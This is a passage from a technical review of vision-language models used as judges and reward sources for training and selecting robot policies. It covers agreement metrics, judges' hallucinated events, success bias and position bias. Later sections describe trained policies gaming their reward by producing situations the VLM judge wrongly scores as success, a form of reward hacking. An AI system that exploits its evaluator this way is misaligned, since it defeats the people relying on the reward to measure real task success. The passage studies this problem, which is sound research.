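| Wang and colleagues (R2S-Eval, calibrated simulation) | Better of two robot videos | Eight open VLMs | Majority of three | 86.7% | 90.9% (mean) |
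| Wu and colleagues (RoboAlign-R1) | Order of two scores | GPT-4.1 | Human scores | – | 73.8% |
| Wang and colleagues (TrustRoboReward) | Win, lose or tie | GPT-5-mini | Human labels | – | 82.4% |
| Ma and colleagues (RoboJudge) | Score from 1 to 5 | GPT-5.5 | Expert-settled scores | – | 40.7% |
| *$R^3$* | Grade for a text response | GPT-5.6 Sol | Majority of three | 89% | 93% |

The last column can't be used to rank the judges. Two of these studies tested Qwen3-VL-4B without fine-tuning. It agreed with people on 55.8% of comparisons in TrustRoboReward, 80.5% in R2S-Eval's LIBERO test and 90.0% in the calibrated simulation. The model was the same each time, so the differences come from the tests, which differed in at least four ways.

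#### Pair difficulty

Any judge does well when one robot finishes the task and the other barely moves. The difficulty of the comparison also affects how often people agree with each other. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two people rated generated robot videos for realistic physics and for consistency between camera views. They gave the same score only 53.6% of the time for physics and 56.0% for consistency. A VLM that matched one of them 55% of the time would have a much lower agreement rate than the judges in R2S-Eval, but it would agree with that person about as often as the other rater did.

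#### Ties and partial credit

Random guessing agrees with people 50% of the time when there are two options, and 33% when the options are win, lose and tie. A judge that never declares a tie is also wrong on every pair that people consider equal. This may account for part of Qwen3-VL-4B's low score in TrustRoboReward.

Lenient scoring inflates agreement. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) reports that a VLM was within one level of the majority human label for 96.7% of an agent's runs. The scale had only three levels (failure, partial success and success), so a judge that always answered "partial success" would score 100%.

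Which of two judges agrees better with people can depend on whether agreement is measured by exact scores or by correlation. In the RoboJudge tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest correlation with people on physics of any judge without special training. Yet it gave the same physics score as people for only 24.5% of videos, when random guessing would give 20%. It evidently ordered the videos fairly well, but on a scale shifted from the human one. Such a shift is acceptable in a search, because only the order of the candidates matters.

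#### Majority votes

A majority vote removes some of the errors individual people make, which raises the measured agreement even though the judge hasn't changed. In the estimates for Gran Turismo, a person is right 88% of the time and the VLM 82%, so the two would agree on 74% of pairs. A majority of three such people would be right 96% of the time, and the VLM would agree with that majority on 79% of pairs.

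The human figure can also overstate how often people agree with each other. In *$R^3$*, each annotator matched the majority 94.7% of the time on average, but each annotator's own vote counted toward that majority. If at least two annotators agreed on every response, any two of them agreed only about 89% of the time. The table uses the 89% figure, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's 93% look better.

#### Agreement by chance

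If a policy fails 95% of the time, a judge that always answers "failure" agrees with people on 95% of its rollouts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $a$ is the agreement rate and $e$ is the rate we would expect from two judges who give each answer as often as these two do, but at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common options, $e$ is 50%, and the Gran Turismo rates become 0.57 between people, 0.48 for the VLM with both inputs and 0.26 for the VLM with video only. The video-only VLM therefore has less than half the above-chance agreement with people that people have with each other.

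Kappa is much higher when the judge checks whether something happened. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a VLM reviewed recordings of software agents operating a computer and decided whether each of 518 intermediate steps was complete. Its kappa with the consensus of two annotators was 0.87 for these steps and 0.83 for the final result.

A low kappa should also be interpreted with care. *LH-Bench* (2026) had people and a VLM compare the work of AI agents on office tasks. Both put the same agent first, with a win rate of 81.5% among people and 69.0% with the VLM, yet kappa was only 0.07. The paper attributes this to people and the VLM declaring ties at different rates. However, a finer scale that removed this mismatch raised kappa only to 0.08, so ties can't be the main reason. The lopsided results probably contributed, because two judges who usually favour the same agent will often agree by chance.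 But the low value also means that the VLM was a poor guide to people's preferences in individual comparisons, even though it identified their overall favourite.

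## What do VLM judges miss?

VLM judges are fairly good at identifying which object moved and where it ended up. They are much worse at identifying whether a gripper made contact, which foot landed first, or in what order events happened, and these details often determine which of two similar policies is better. Judges also report events that didn't happen, and their verdicts can depend on the order of the videos and on which model is the judge.

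### Wrong gaits with good ratings

When three VLMs judged gaits for a simulated robot dog in the evaluation of ROOT, they gave good ratings to several that did badly on the simulator's measure. Sadikoglu and colleagues showed the VLMs each policy from three angles, along with some facts from the simulator. The comparison included two earlier systems, Language to Rewards and LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences.

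| System | Trot: rating (1 to 5) | Trot: accuracy | Pace: rating (1 to 5) | Pace: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 4.50 | 78.4% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 4.56 | 74.9% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% | 4.39 | 77.5% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% | 4.39 | 13.7% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% | 4.17 | 7.5% |

LAPP's trot scored almost 4 out of 5 despite an accuracy of zero. The panel made a worse mistake with the trot from Language to Rewards, rating it above Text2Reward's, which was eight times as accurate.

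Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that VLM ratings alone can't show that the legs are correctly coordinated. This is probably right, but the accuracy figures for these two gaits don't measure only coordination. Each is the product of how long the robot stays up, how well it keeps to a commanded speed, how well its foot contacts match the gait, and how smoothly it moves. A robot with a perfect trot at the wrong speed would score badly, even though the task description calls for a steady speed without giving a number. So the panel may have been right about some gaits that the metric rejected.

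The canter gives clearer evidence because its accuracy depends mainly on the order of the footfalls. The panel gave a rating of 3.50 to a policy with 19.1% accuracy, but only 3.22 and 2.72 to policies with 70.8% and 67.8%. A search selecting by rating among these three would have kept the least accurate policy.

When a VLM disagrees with the simulator's state-based metric, we can't assume that the VLM is wrong, because the metric can be wrong too. For the canter and the crawling tasks, the metric normally counts a foot as touching the ground if it is less than 5 cm up, and it ignores posture. On the crab crawl, Text2Reward's policy scored higher on accuracy than ROOT's (65.2% against 47.7%), but the panel rated ROOT's far higher (4.44 against 2.72), and people preferred ROOT's to those of the earlier methods as a group.

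### Small visual differences

Candidates in a reward search often behave alike, so a judge has to notice small differences. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this, using simulated kitchen tasks that involved moving objects between places such as a counter, a cabinet and a stove. They collected successful and failed rollouts that began from matching conditions, then asked models to compare the progress shown in closely matched images.

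Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 49.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3's accuracy ranged from 39.8% to 70.6% across the eight tasks. On three of them its accuracy was below 43%, so the model may have been following a misleading cue instead of guessing. The same kind of model does well when the images are far apart in time, because then it only has to tell the start of a task from the end.

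Training helps a great deal. Sudhakar and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM on successful and failed rollouts. It reached 93.6%, and 91.4% on objects not in its training data. Training on successes alone gave 88.6%. They then used the fine-tuned VLM to choose among a robot's possible next actions, based on a video model's prediction of each action's outcome. On a real robot, this raised successful stacking attempts from 23 to 32 out of 50.

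The images therefore contain enough information to judge these cases, and general-purpose models fail to use it. But the fine-tuned critic was trained on the same family of kitchen tasks, and judges trained this way have done much worse on unfamiliar data.

### Failures that look like successes

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested whether VLMs can tell if a robot succeeded. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, and used each source's own labels. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people had staged or edited most of the others.

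The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises. A model that always answers "success" gets 0.50, however many attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average of the 13 models, at 0.77. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.69.

These averages conceal large differences between sources:

| Type of attempt | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
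|---|---|---|
| Real robot tasks with deliberate mistakes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Moving items from one bin to another | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Varied tasks run by several laboratories | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Everyday skills with a person steering the robot | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Assembly that depends on precise contact | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The bin-moving source has only 13 successes, so the gap between the models there is uncertain. The low scores on assembly are more reliable, because no model did better than 0.60 and the average was 0.52. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the evidence needed to decide the outcome matters more than the type of robot. It is easy to see that a robot has picked up the wrong object, but whether a peg sits fully in its hole may depend on a few dozen pixels.

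#### A lean towards success

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's written reasoning. They found that when the evidence was unclear, Gemma often mentioned the problem but still answered "success". In one case, a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma wrote "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" and never answered the question. In another, one camera appeared to show grapes in the gripper, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma relied on the first view.

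It also seemed to judge the approach instead of the result, counting a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. These examples come from an informal reading of one model's errors, so they don't show how common each type is. On a separate set of 30 failed attempts, Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 40% as failures and Gemma 73%.

The judges' bias towards success depends on how a policy fails. A constant bias would do little harm in a search, because it would help every candidate equally, but this one can change their ranking. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time, and one fails by dropping objects while the other leaves pegs slightly short of the hole. If a judge recognises every success but detects only 90% of the drops and 20% of the short pegs, it will give the first policy a success rate of 55% and the second 90%. It would rank the second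 policy higher because its failures are harder to see, and a policy could learn to exploit this kind of error in training.

More reasoning may not help. Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning for its wrong answers and 1,464 for its right ones. Navasardyan and colleagues take this as evidence that more effort doesn't remove the bias. But harder cases would produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so the comparison only shows that unusually short reasoning didn't cause the errors. Varying the model's reasoning limit on the same videos would test the claim directly.

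#### A closer view

Cropping the video raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. The model first looked at four frames and drew a box around the area that would show the outcome, then judged the video cropped to that box. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, from 0.69 to 0.80, was on a simulated source with a wide view and small objects. On the assembly tasks, accuracy rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

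Cropping can't add detail that the camera didn't record. A search that runs in a simulator can do better by rendering a close-up of the peg or reading the contact forces from the simulator's data.

#### Specialists that don't travel

Navasardyan and colleagues tested five VLMs that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures. All five scored below their base models. For example, RoboReward-8B scored 0.62 and its base model scored 0.68. Guardian nearly tied with its base model overall, but only because two of the 13 sources came from its own developers. On the other 11, it scored 0.60 and its base model scored 0.64.

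The published accuracy of one specialist model, RoboFAC-7B, had looked much better. It scored 80.6% on its own test, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored about the same. On a balanced sample from the same source, it answered "failure" for nearly every attempt, including all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

This seems to conflict with the 93.6% that Sudhakar and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning, and with the gains from fine-tuning in the agreement studies. The results probably differ because those judges were tested on tasks or scoring systems similar to the ones they had trained on. A judge fine-tuned this way may be good enough for a search on one robot and one family of tasks, but it would be risky to download a specialist judge and trust its published accuracy on a new robot.

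### Order, manner and invented events

Success at some tasks depends on the order of the steps as well as the final state. Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) tested models on such tasks in *ViSTa Dataset*, using more than 4,000 videos of household and Minecraft tasks, each with one to eight actions. A model had to match each video to the right description. In the hardest sets, every description listed the same actions in a different order. For example, one video showed someone putting a fork in a sink, turning on the water and picking the fork up again. In another, the person picked up the fork first.

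GPT-4o was the best of the three models tested. On these reordered sets, its score began to fall after four actions and was about half its original level at eight. It did much better when the descriptions contained different actions. So did CLIP, an older model, even though Wybitul and colleagues applied it by averaging over the frames, which removes all information about order. A model can therefore pass many tests of long videos just by recognising the objects in them.

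GPT-4o received 16 frames per video, about two per action in the longest videos, so missing frames may explain part of the drop. Some policy judges have the same limit. RDA's judge, for example, receives 20 images for up to about ten subtasks.

#### Finding faults in good behaviour

A robot can complete a task but do it badly, for example by handing someone scissors with the points first. *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4V can detect this. The study used 175 videos of 51 household tasks, mostly filmed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. Some videos show a task done badly, and others show the same task done well. GPT-4V received up to 30 frames from each video and had to list anything undesirable.

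On the bad videos, it found 69% of the faults that people had marked. Only 62% of its criticisms were valid. Guan and colleagues sorted the errors in its 262 criticisms into types:

- **Events that never happened.** This was by far the most common type, with 116 cases. The model might describe a spill or a collision that isn't in the video.
- **Wrong causes.** The model saw a real problem but blamed an unrelated event, or one that it had invented.
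- **Harmless behaviour.** Twice, the model objected to something that was fine in context, such as a robot letting go of scissors that a person was already holding firmly.

Even valid criticisms often left out a cause the robot could act on. When sauce dripped from a spoon onto the counter, GPT-4V reported the drips but not that the robot should have waited for the spoon to drain. The program controlling the robot then changed the spoon's path and spilled sauce again.

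GPT-4V did far worse on the good videos. It correctly found nothing wrong in only 6% of them, and almost all of its complaints about the others described events that never happened. If a critique in a system like RDA or ROOT contains an invented fault, the search may use a whole training run trying to fix it.

GPT-4 found the fault in 110 of 114 bad videos when it read a person's written account of each one instead of viewing it. The accounts made the task easier by leaving out irrelevant details, but the result still suggests that GPT-4V missed faults mostly because it misperceived the videos, rather than because it lacked knowledge of good behaviour. This fits the Gran Turismo study, in which the VLM agreed with people only 63% of the time when it had the video without the game's data.

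Guan and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4V which of the events it had mentioned were not in the video. The share of valid criticisms rose from 62% to 98%, and GPT-4V accepted 98% of the good videos. But the share of bad videos it flagged fell from 93% to 78%, evidently because it had flagged some of them earlier for faults it invented. People did the checking, so the figures show what a perfect fact-checker would achieve. ROOT's rule that measurements override the critique is a partial version of this check.

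#### Comparing helps, until there is nothing to choose

GPT-4V preferred the good video to the bad one in 96% of pairs, although it hardly ever recognised a good video shown alone. This strongly supports pairwise judging when the difference is clear.

However, when both videos were good or both were bad, it always described one as perfect and the other as flawed. Early in a search, all the candidates may be bad. A judge like this would still report that one of them drove perfectly, and its explanation would sound just as confident as a correct one.

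#### Do newer models still do this?

Gemma 4, released in 2026, made the same kind of error in FailBench. In one video, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

Gemma was asked to check for success and reported success that hadn't happened, whereas GPT-4V, when asked to look for faults, reported some that weren't there. The wording of the question may influence a judge's answer, but these are different models, so other explanations are possible. Asking both questions about the same rollout would be an easy way to test this.

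Recent evidence on manner is limited. Wu and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, on robot paths. When a robot moved around a room, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right path for 74.4% of instructions about distance from objects and 63.9% of those about the shape of the path. Only 36 instructions were about shape, so this gap could be due to chance. For robot-arm movements, the best score was slightly higher for shape than for distance.

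The models often confused the shortest path with the longest, and sometimes chose a path in a colour that wasn't in the picture. A program can measure the length of a path exactly, so there is no reason to ask a VLM about it.

### Position and choice of judge

In R2S-Eval, the judges changed their choice in 8.5% of cases when Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the two videos. If one video was better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so these changes make at least 4.25% of all verdicts wrong, averaged over both orders.

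On average, the judges disagreed with people on 9.1% of pairs from the same simulator. If those pairs were typical, unstable verdicts could account for nearly half of the disagreement.

Some of this instability may be random rather than position bias, because the lean Wang and colleagues describe is slight and appears on near ties. If every change had favoured the video shown as A, A would have won about 54% of all comparisons. A judge might also change its answer if it saw the same pair twice in the same order, but Wang and colleagues don't report that test. Randomising which video is shown as A evens out the bias across policies, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate.

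Different VLMs may also judge the same run differently. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) ran a robot policy inside world models, which are trained to generate video of what would follow each action. Three VLMs then looked at 16 frames from each run and judged whether the robot had completed its task. Their agreement was high on the simplest tasks but varied more on tasks with precise positioning, contact, soft objects or stacking, which are close to the areas where FailBench found the most errors. Visual glitches in the generated videos may have added to the disagreement.

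Nilaksh and colleagues kept the two judges that agreed most, though their agreement was only moderate by Cohen's kappa, and counted a run as successful only if both judged it successful. This makes false successes less likely, but agreement between two VLMs isn't evidence that either is right. In FailBench, the two models with the most similar errors were specialists that answered "failure" to almost everything. Both were wrong on 82% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong, compared with an average of 28% for all pairs of models.

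In FailBench, a majority vote among the three best models scored only slightly higher than the best one alone (0.78 compared with 0.76), and it scored just 0.55 on contact-rich assembly. Most models make different mistakes, and all three were wrong together on only 134 attempts, or 6% of the total. But a majority vote fails whenever two of the three are wrong, which evidently happened much more often. Using three models also costs about three times as much as using one.

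### Are newer models fixing these errors?

Much of this evidence comes from models that were old by late 2026. GPT-4V dates from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024, and FailBench's best model from 2025. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, and there is good evidence that their basic perception has improved.

*HumanVQA* (2026) compares models with people on questions about images. Gemini-3.8-Flash missed only 28 questions that people as a group got right. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models. But all 11 were right on only 261, so at least one was wrong on about half. A new model may therefore still have blind spots that its overall score doesn't show.

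Other tests show weaknesses that nearly all models share. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gave eight models 2,876 visual questions, with three tries at each. For 16% of them, no model gave a correct answer on any try. For counting questions, the figure was 61.8%. GPT-6-Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but it was behind Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. Counting matters for judging policies when the task description includes laps, strides or overtakes, though a simulator's log can usually supply the number.

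*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception errors and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common single cause was missing a decisive visual cue. When five or more models failed on the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. This is another reason for caution about panels, because the judges may all overlook the same thing on the hardest cases.

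VLMs can also be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly all of them, but they were often inconsistent from one try to the next and between variants. The inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped only to a limited extent. Swapping the order of two videos is also a small change that shouldn't affect the judgment, so position effects may persist even in models that can answer almost every question.

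The RoboJudge tests showed uneven progress on robot videos. The four perception benchmarks don't test whether a model can judge a policy, so they can't show how much of the problem remains. FailBench could measure this more directly, because its data and code are public. If late-2026 models can see contact, they should score well above 0.60 on its assembly tasks.

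## Is it riskier to train on a judge's preferences than to select with them?

Training on a judge's preferences is usually riskier than selecting with them, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge only selects among finished policies, it can pick one that exploits its mistakes only if such a policy has already appeared by chance. The difference in risk shrinks if the search runs for many rounds or if the judge's comments also guide the next reward function.

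The Gran Turismo search uses the judge's 40 verdicts per run mainly to select policies, which train on reward functions written in code. The alternative is to collect thousands of verdicts and fit a reward model, a neural network whose output is higher for behaviour that the judge prefers. A policy then trains to maximise that output, often over a million steps or more, and each step is another chance to find behaviour that the network scores too highly.

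### From CLIP to learned rewards

Before VLMs could compare two images and explain the difference, researchers took visual rewards from CLIP. It has one network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for text, and its training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together. For a task description $l$ and an image $o$, the reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

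$$r(o) = \frac{F_L(l)\cdot F_I(o)}{\|F_L(l)\|\,\|F_I(o)\|}$$

This requires no labels, but the scores are noisy. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on RL-VLM-F, the CLIP reward solved only the easiest of seven simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart.

RL-VLM-F learns its reward from comparisons instead. One run goes as follows:

1. The policy acts, and the system stores an image of every step.
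2. At regular intervals, the system draws random pairs of stored images. For the three tabletop robot tasks, it draws 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, up to a limit of 20,000 pairs.
3. The VLM compares each pair with its two-stage prompt and answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal or 1 if the second is. The system discards pairs labelled −1 (no clear difference).
4. The reward model trains on the remaining labels.
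5. The system recalculates the reward for every stored step with the updated model, and the policy continues training.

Step 4 uses the Bradley-Terry model with images in place of policies. If the VLM preferred image $s_w$ to image $s_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(r(s_w))}{\exp(r(s_w)) + \exp(r(s_l))} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(s_w) - r(s_l))}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 0.69 when they are equal, 0.13 when the preferred image's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Training therefore raises the reward of images that tend to win and lowers the reward of images that tend to lose.

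Wang and colleagues compared the VLM's labels with labels computed from each benchmark's own reward function. The VLM's labels produced policies that were at least as good on six of the seven tasks, all except cloth folding. The policies were better at sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark's reward function also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. Asking the VLM for a score from 0 to 1 did worse on every task. For opening a drawer, most of the scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything.

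In the tabletop tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent to focus the VLM on the object. This may well have improved the labels, but it also means the reward can't reflect how the robot moved its arm. A policy that swung the arm wildly would lose no reward as long as the cube ended up in the hole.

### Why inaccurate labels can be good enough

Wang and colleagues sorted the image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true progress. As the difference grew, the VLM made fewer errors and abstained less often. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

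Later studies measured the overall accuracy of the labels. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini's labels were 69% to 81% accurate on four robot tasks. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's were 70% to 91% accurate on ten tasks, four of them in Minecraft.

A policy can learn from labels like these because random errors largely cancel out. Suppose that the VLM labels a certain kind of pair wrongly with probability $e$. With enough labels, the loss is lowest when the difference in reward is

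$$\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The difference in reward is 0.85 if 30% of the labels are wrong and 1.39 if 20% are wrong. More errors make the difference smaller, but the better image still gets the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

The danger comes from pairs on which the judge is usually wrong. In Chen and colleagues' test, CLIP picked the wrong image in 93 of 100 pairs for the drawer task. More labels of this kind would only strengthen a reward model's preference for a closed drawer over an open one. A judge with an average accuracy of 80% can still have a small set of cases like this, and a policy in training will move towards them if they offer more reward than doing the task.

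### Repairs and their measured effects

Several groups have tried to make learned rewards more reliable. Most of their tests measure whether the policy solves the task, so they give only indirect evidence of whether it exploits the reward.

#### Showing the whole path

RL-VLM-F judges single images, so two rollouts that end in the same place look the same. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) adds the path of the robot's gripper to the final image, drawn in a colour that darkens over time. For rollouts with nearly identical end states, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's labels from 68% to 84%. The benefit was smaller when the outcomes clearly differed. The drawn path can show a detour but not how hard the gripper squeezed.

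VARP also subtracts the total reward that the current policy earns, multiplied by a constant, from the reward model's loss. Singh and colleagues report that this reduced their measure of misalignment from 0.35 to 0.15. I'm not sure why it should prevent reward hacking, because the reward model can lower this loss by giving more reward to whatever the policy already does, including an exploit. They also tested this change with labels that a program generated from the true reward, so it is unclear whether the change helps against a VLM's mistakes.

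#### Asking people about the uncertain pairs

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) combined machine labels with human ones. The machine labels come from LIV, a CLIP-style model that scores every image in two short rollout segments. The segment with the higher total is labeled as the preferred one.

The system then checks each label against the reward model. If the reward model gives the label a probability of $P$, the disagreement is $-\log P$, which is 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 2.3 for 10%. The system keeps labels with low disagreement and reverses those with very high disagreement. It sends a sample of the rest to a person, and the person's answers also help fine-tune the judge.

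With 1,000 human labels, this system matched the success rate of an older method that used 2,000. When Ghosh and colleagues moved a fine-tuned judge from one task to a related one, such as from closing a door to closing a drawer, 500 human labels were enough. Without any human labels, the system failed, even with the machine labels filtered. The reward model had been trained on the same judge's labels, so its predictions matched the judge's consistent mistakes and the filter didn't remove them.

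#### Leaving out the reward model

Luu and colleagues' method, PLARE, trains the policy directly on the labels. It uses the Bradley-Terry model again, but the score of a segment is now

$$\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely than those in rejected ones.

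They used 10,000 comparisons per task, with three frames from each segment. The recordings came from 2,500 existing attempts, about half of them successful:

| Method | Average success on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 51.9% |
| RL-VLM-F, same labels | 61.7% |
| PLARE | 70.0% |
| PLARE's training method with true labels | 78.3% |

PLARE closed about half the gap between RL-VLM-F and training with true labels. Its policy is also less able to exploit the judge's errors, because it learns only from recorded behaviour and never explores to find new behaviour that the judge overrates. But RL-VLM-F used the same recordings here, so its policy didn't explore either, and the comparison doesn't show whether leaving out the reward model prevents reward hacking.

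#### Rewarding progress

A reward model like RL-VLM-F's gives every image a fixed value, which assumes that all situations can be ranked from worst to best. Chen and colleagues show that this assumption fails for an agent that has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. No position on the ring is better than another, so the agent learns nothing useful from a reward for positions.

VLM-AR3L adds a second network that compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. It gives a reward of 1 for progress, −1 for going backwards and 0 if the comparison is inconclusive. A result counts as progress only if it holds when the two images are given in the opposite order. Removing this check lowered performance. The final reward is the average of this signal and an RL-VLM-F-style reward.

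Both systems used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. They solved all six of the simpler tasks, so only the Minecraft tasks separate them:

| Task | Label accuracy | Success: RL-VLM-F | Success: VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 82% | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 78% | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 80% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 76% | 29% | 52% |

The judge's accuracy poorly predicts which of these tasks a policy will solve. On a task about moving a glass of water without spilling it, the labels were only 70% accurate, yet both systems succeeded every time. The Minecraft tasks are harder in other ways, and even a hand-written reward with full access to the game reached only 58% on hunting a cow. But when Chen and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed the judge, more accurate judges generally trained better policies.

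These success rates come from the best checkpoint of each run, with three runs per task and five test episodes per run. Reporting only the best checkpoint hides any later decline. Choosing that checkpoint also requires the true success rate, which someone who needs a VLM judge may not have.

#### Training a judge on robot comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, fine-tuned a VLM with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. It learned to estimate progress in every frame of a successful recording and to say which of two recordings better follows an instruction. They built the pairs without new human labels, using three methods:

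- They paired a success with a failure at the same task.
- They paired a correct recording with one of a different task.
- They paired a recording with a version that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Training on comparisons made the model much better at ranking attempts. Liang and colleagues tested it on recordings from new scenes, some with kinds of robot it hadn't trained on, and measured Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.31 when the model learned only from progress, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons also included failed attempts.

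The model's rewards also worked on a real robot, where training with them raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, with each rate measured over 20 trials. This is good evidence that a policy can train on a visual judge's rewards without exploiting the judge, at least over a short run on a simple task.

### When policies exploit the judge

Other judges did much worse when policies trained on them. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a simulated nut-assembly task, with a general-purpose VLM as the only source of reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, and the policy learned to produce the situations that triggered these early reports.

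Liang and colleagues describe a similar case on the real robot, where they repeated their experiment with rewards from RoboReward-4B, another VLM fine-tuned to judge robots. It often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The reward also decided when an attempt was over, so these errors ended attempts early and taught the robot to repeat the mistake. Success reached 55% with RoboReward-4B, compared with 85% with their own model. On a two-stage task, success stayed at 20% with RoboReward-4B, while their own model raised it to 70%.

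*RoboReward* (2026), the paper that introduced this judge, had found the same kind of error in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robots. In one recording, the model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that ended up holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there. In another, it gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that pulled a drawer open as instructed. Some of the errors occurred during reinforcement learning, where scoring a failure as a success rewards the wrong behaviour and missing a success weakens the right one.

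These cases fit the bias towards success that FailBench found in VLM judges. False successes are particularly harmful in training. If a policy succeeds in 1% of its early attempts and the judge wrongly approves 5% of the failures, about five in six rewards go to failures. Training then makes those failures more common, unless the policy happens to find real success first.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

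A test on fixed pairs can't answer this, because the policy changes what the judge has to evaluate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied the problem with language models that write stories.

They first trained a large judge to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs that it hadn't trained on. This reference judge then labelled pairs of stories, and smaller judges of five sizes trained on its labels. Half of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and the rest reasoned in writing first. Each smaller judge then trained a story-writing policy by repeatedly choosing the better of two new stories, and the reference judge rated the results.

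The judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that gave only a verdict trained the policy with the higher peak rating. The average gap over all eight was 126 Elo points, at which the higher-rated policy would win about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the gap was larger than chance variation in the comparisons would explain.

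Raychev and colleagues also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version with 82.3%, so a few points of accuracy may not matter. Large differences evidently do, because judges trained for the task produced policies with much higher peaks than the same models without training. The untrained reasoning judge was only about 60% accurate.

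Policies also got worse after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of the run with reasoning judges and 60 with the other judges. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the largest policy peaked at step 130 and the next largest at about step 320. This may be because a more capable policy finds the judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues didn't test this.

More optimisation was not always harmful. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, Raychev and colleagues loosened the limit on how far the policy could move from its starting point. The reference judge rated the loosest setting highest.

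#### How far this applies to policies on video

The study is about text, and its final ratings come from a model instead of people. The reference judge also gives only a verdict, so it may share preferences with the other verdict-only judges. When another model compared stories from both kinds of policy in two settings, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance. High ratings also didn't guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line.

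I would not conclude from this that a VLM judge should skip its written analysis. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and in RL-VLM-F the prompt with a separate analysis stage led to better policies on three of four tasks. The warning about fixed pairs probably does apply to robot policies, which also change as they train and will produce behaviour missing from the test set. The agreement rates between VLMs and people on recorded rollouts are therefore better evidence about selecting from similar rollouts than about training on the judge's preferences.

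### How much safer is selection?

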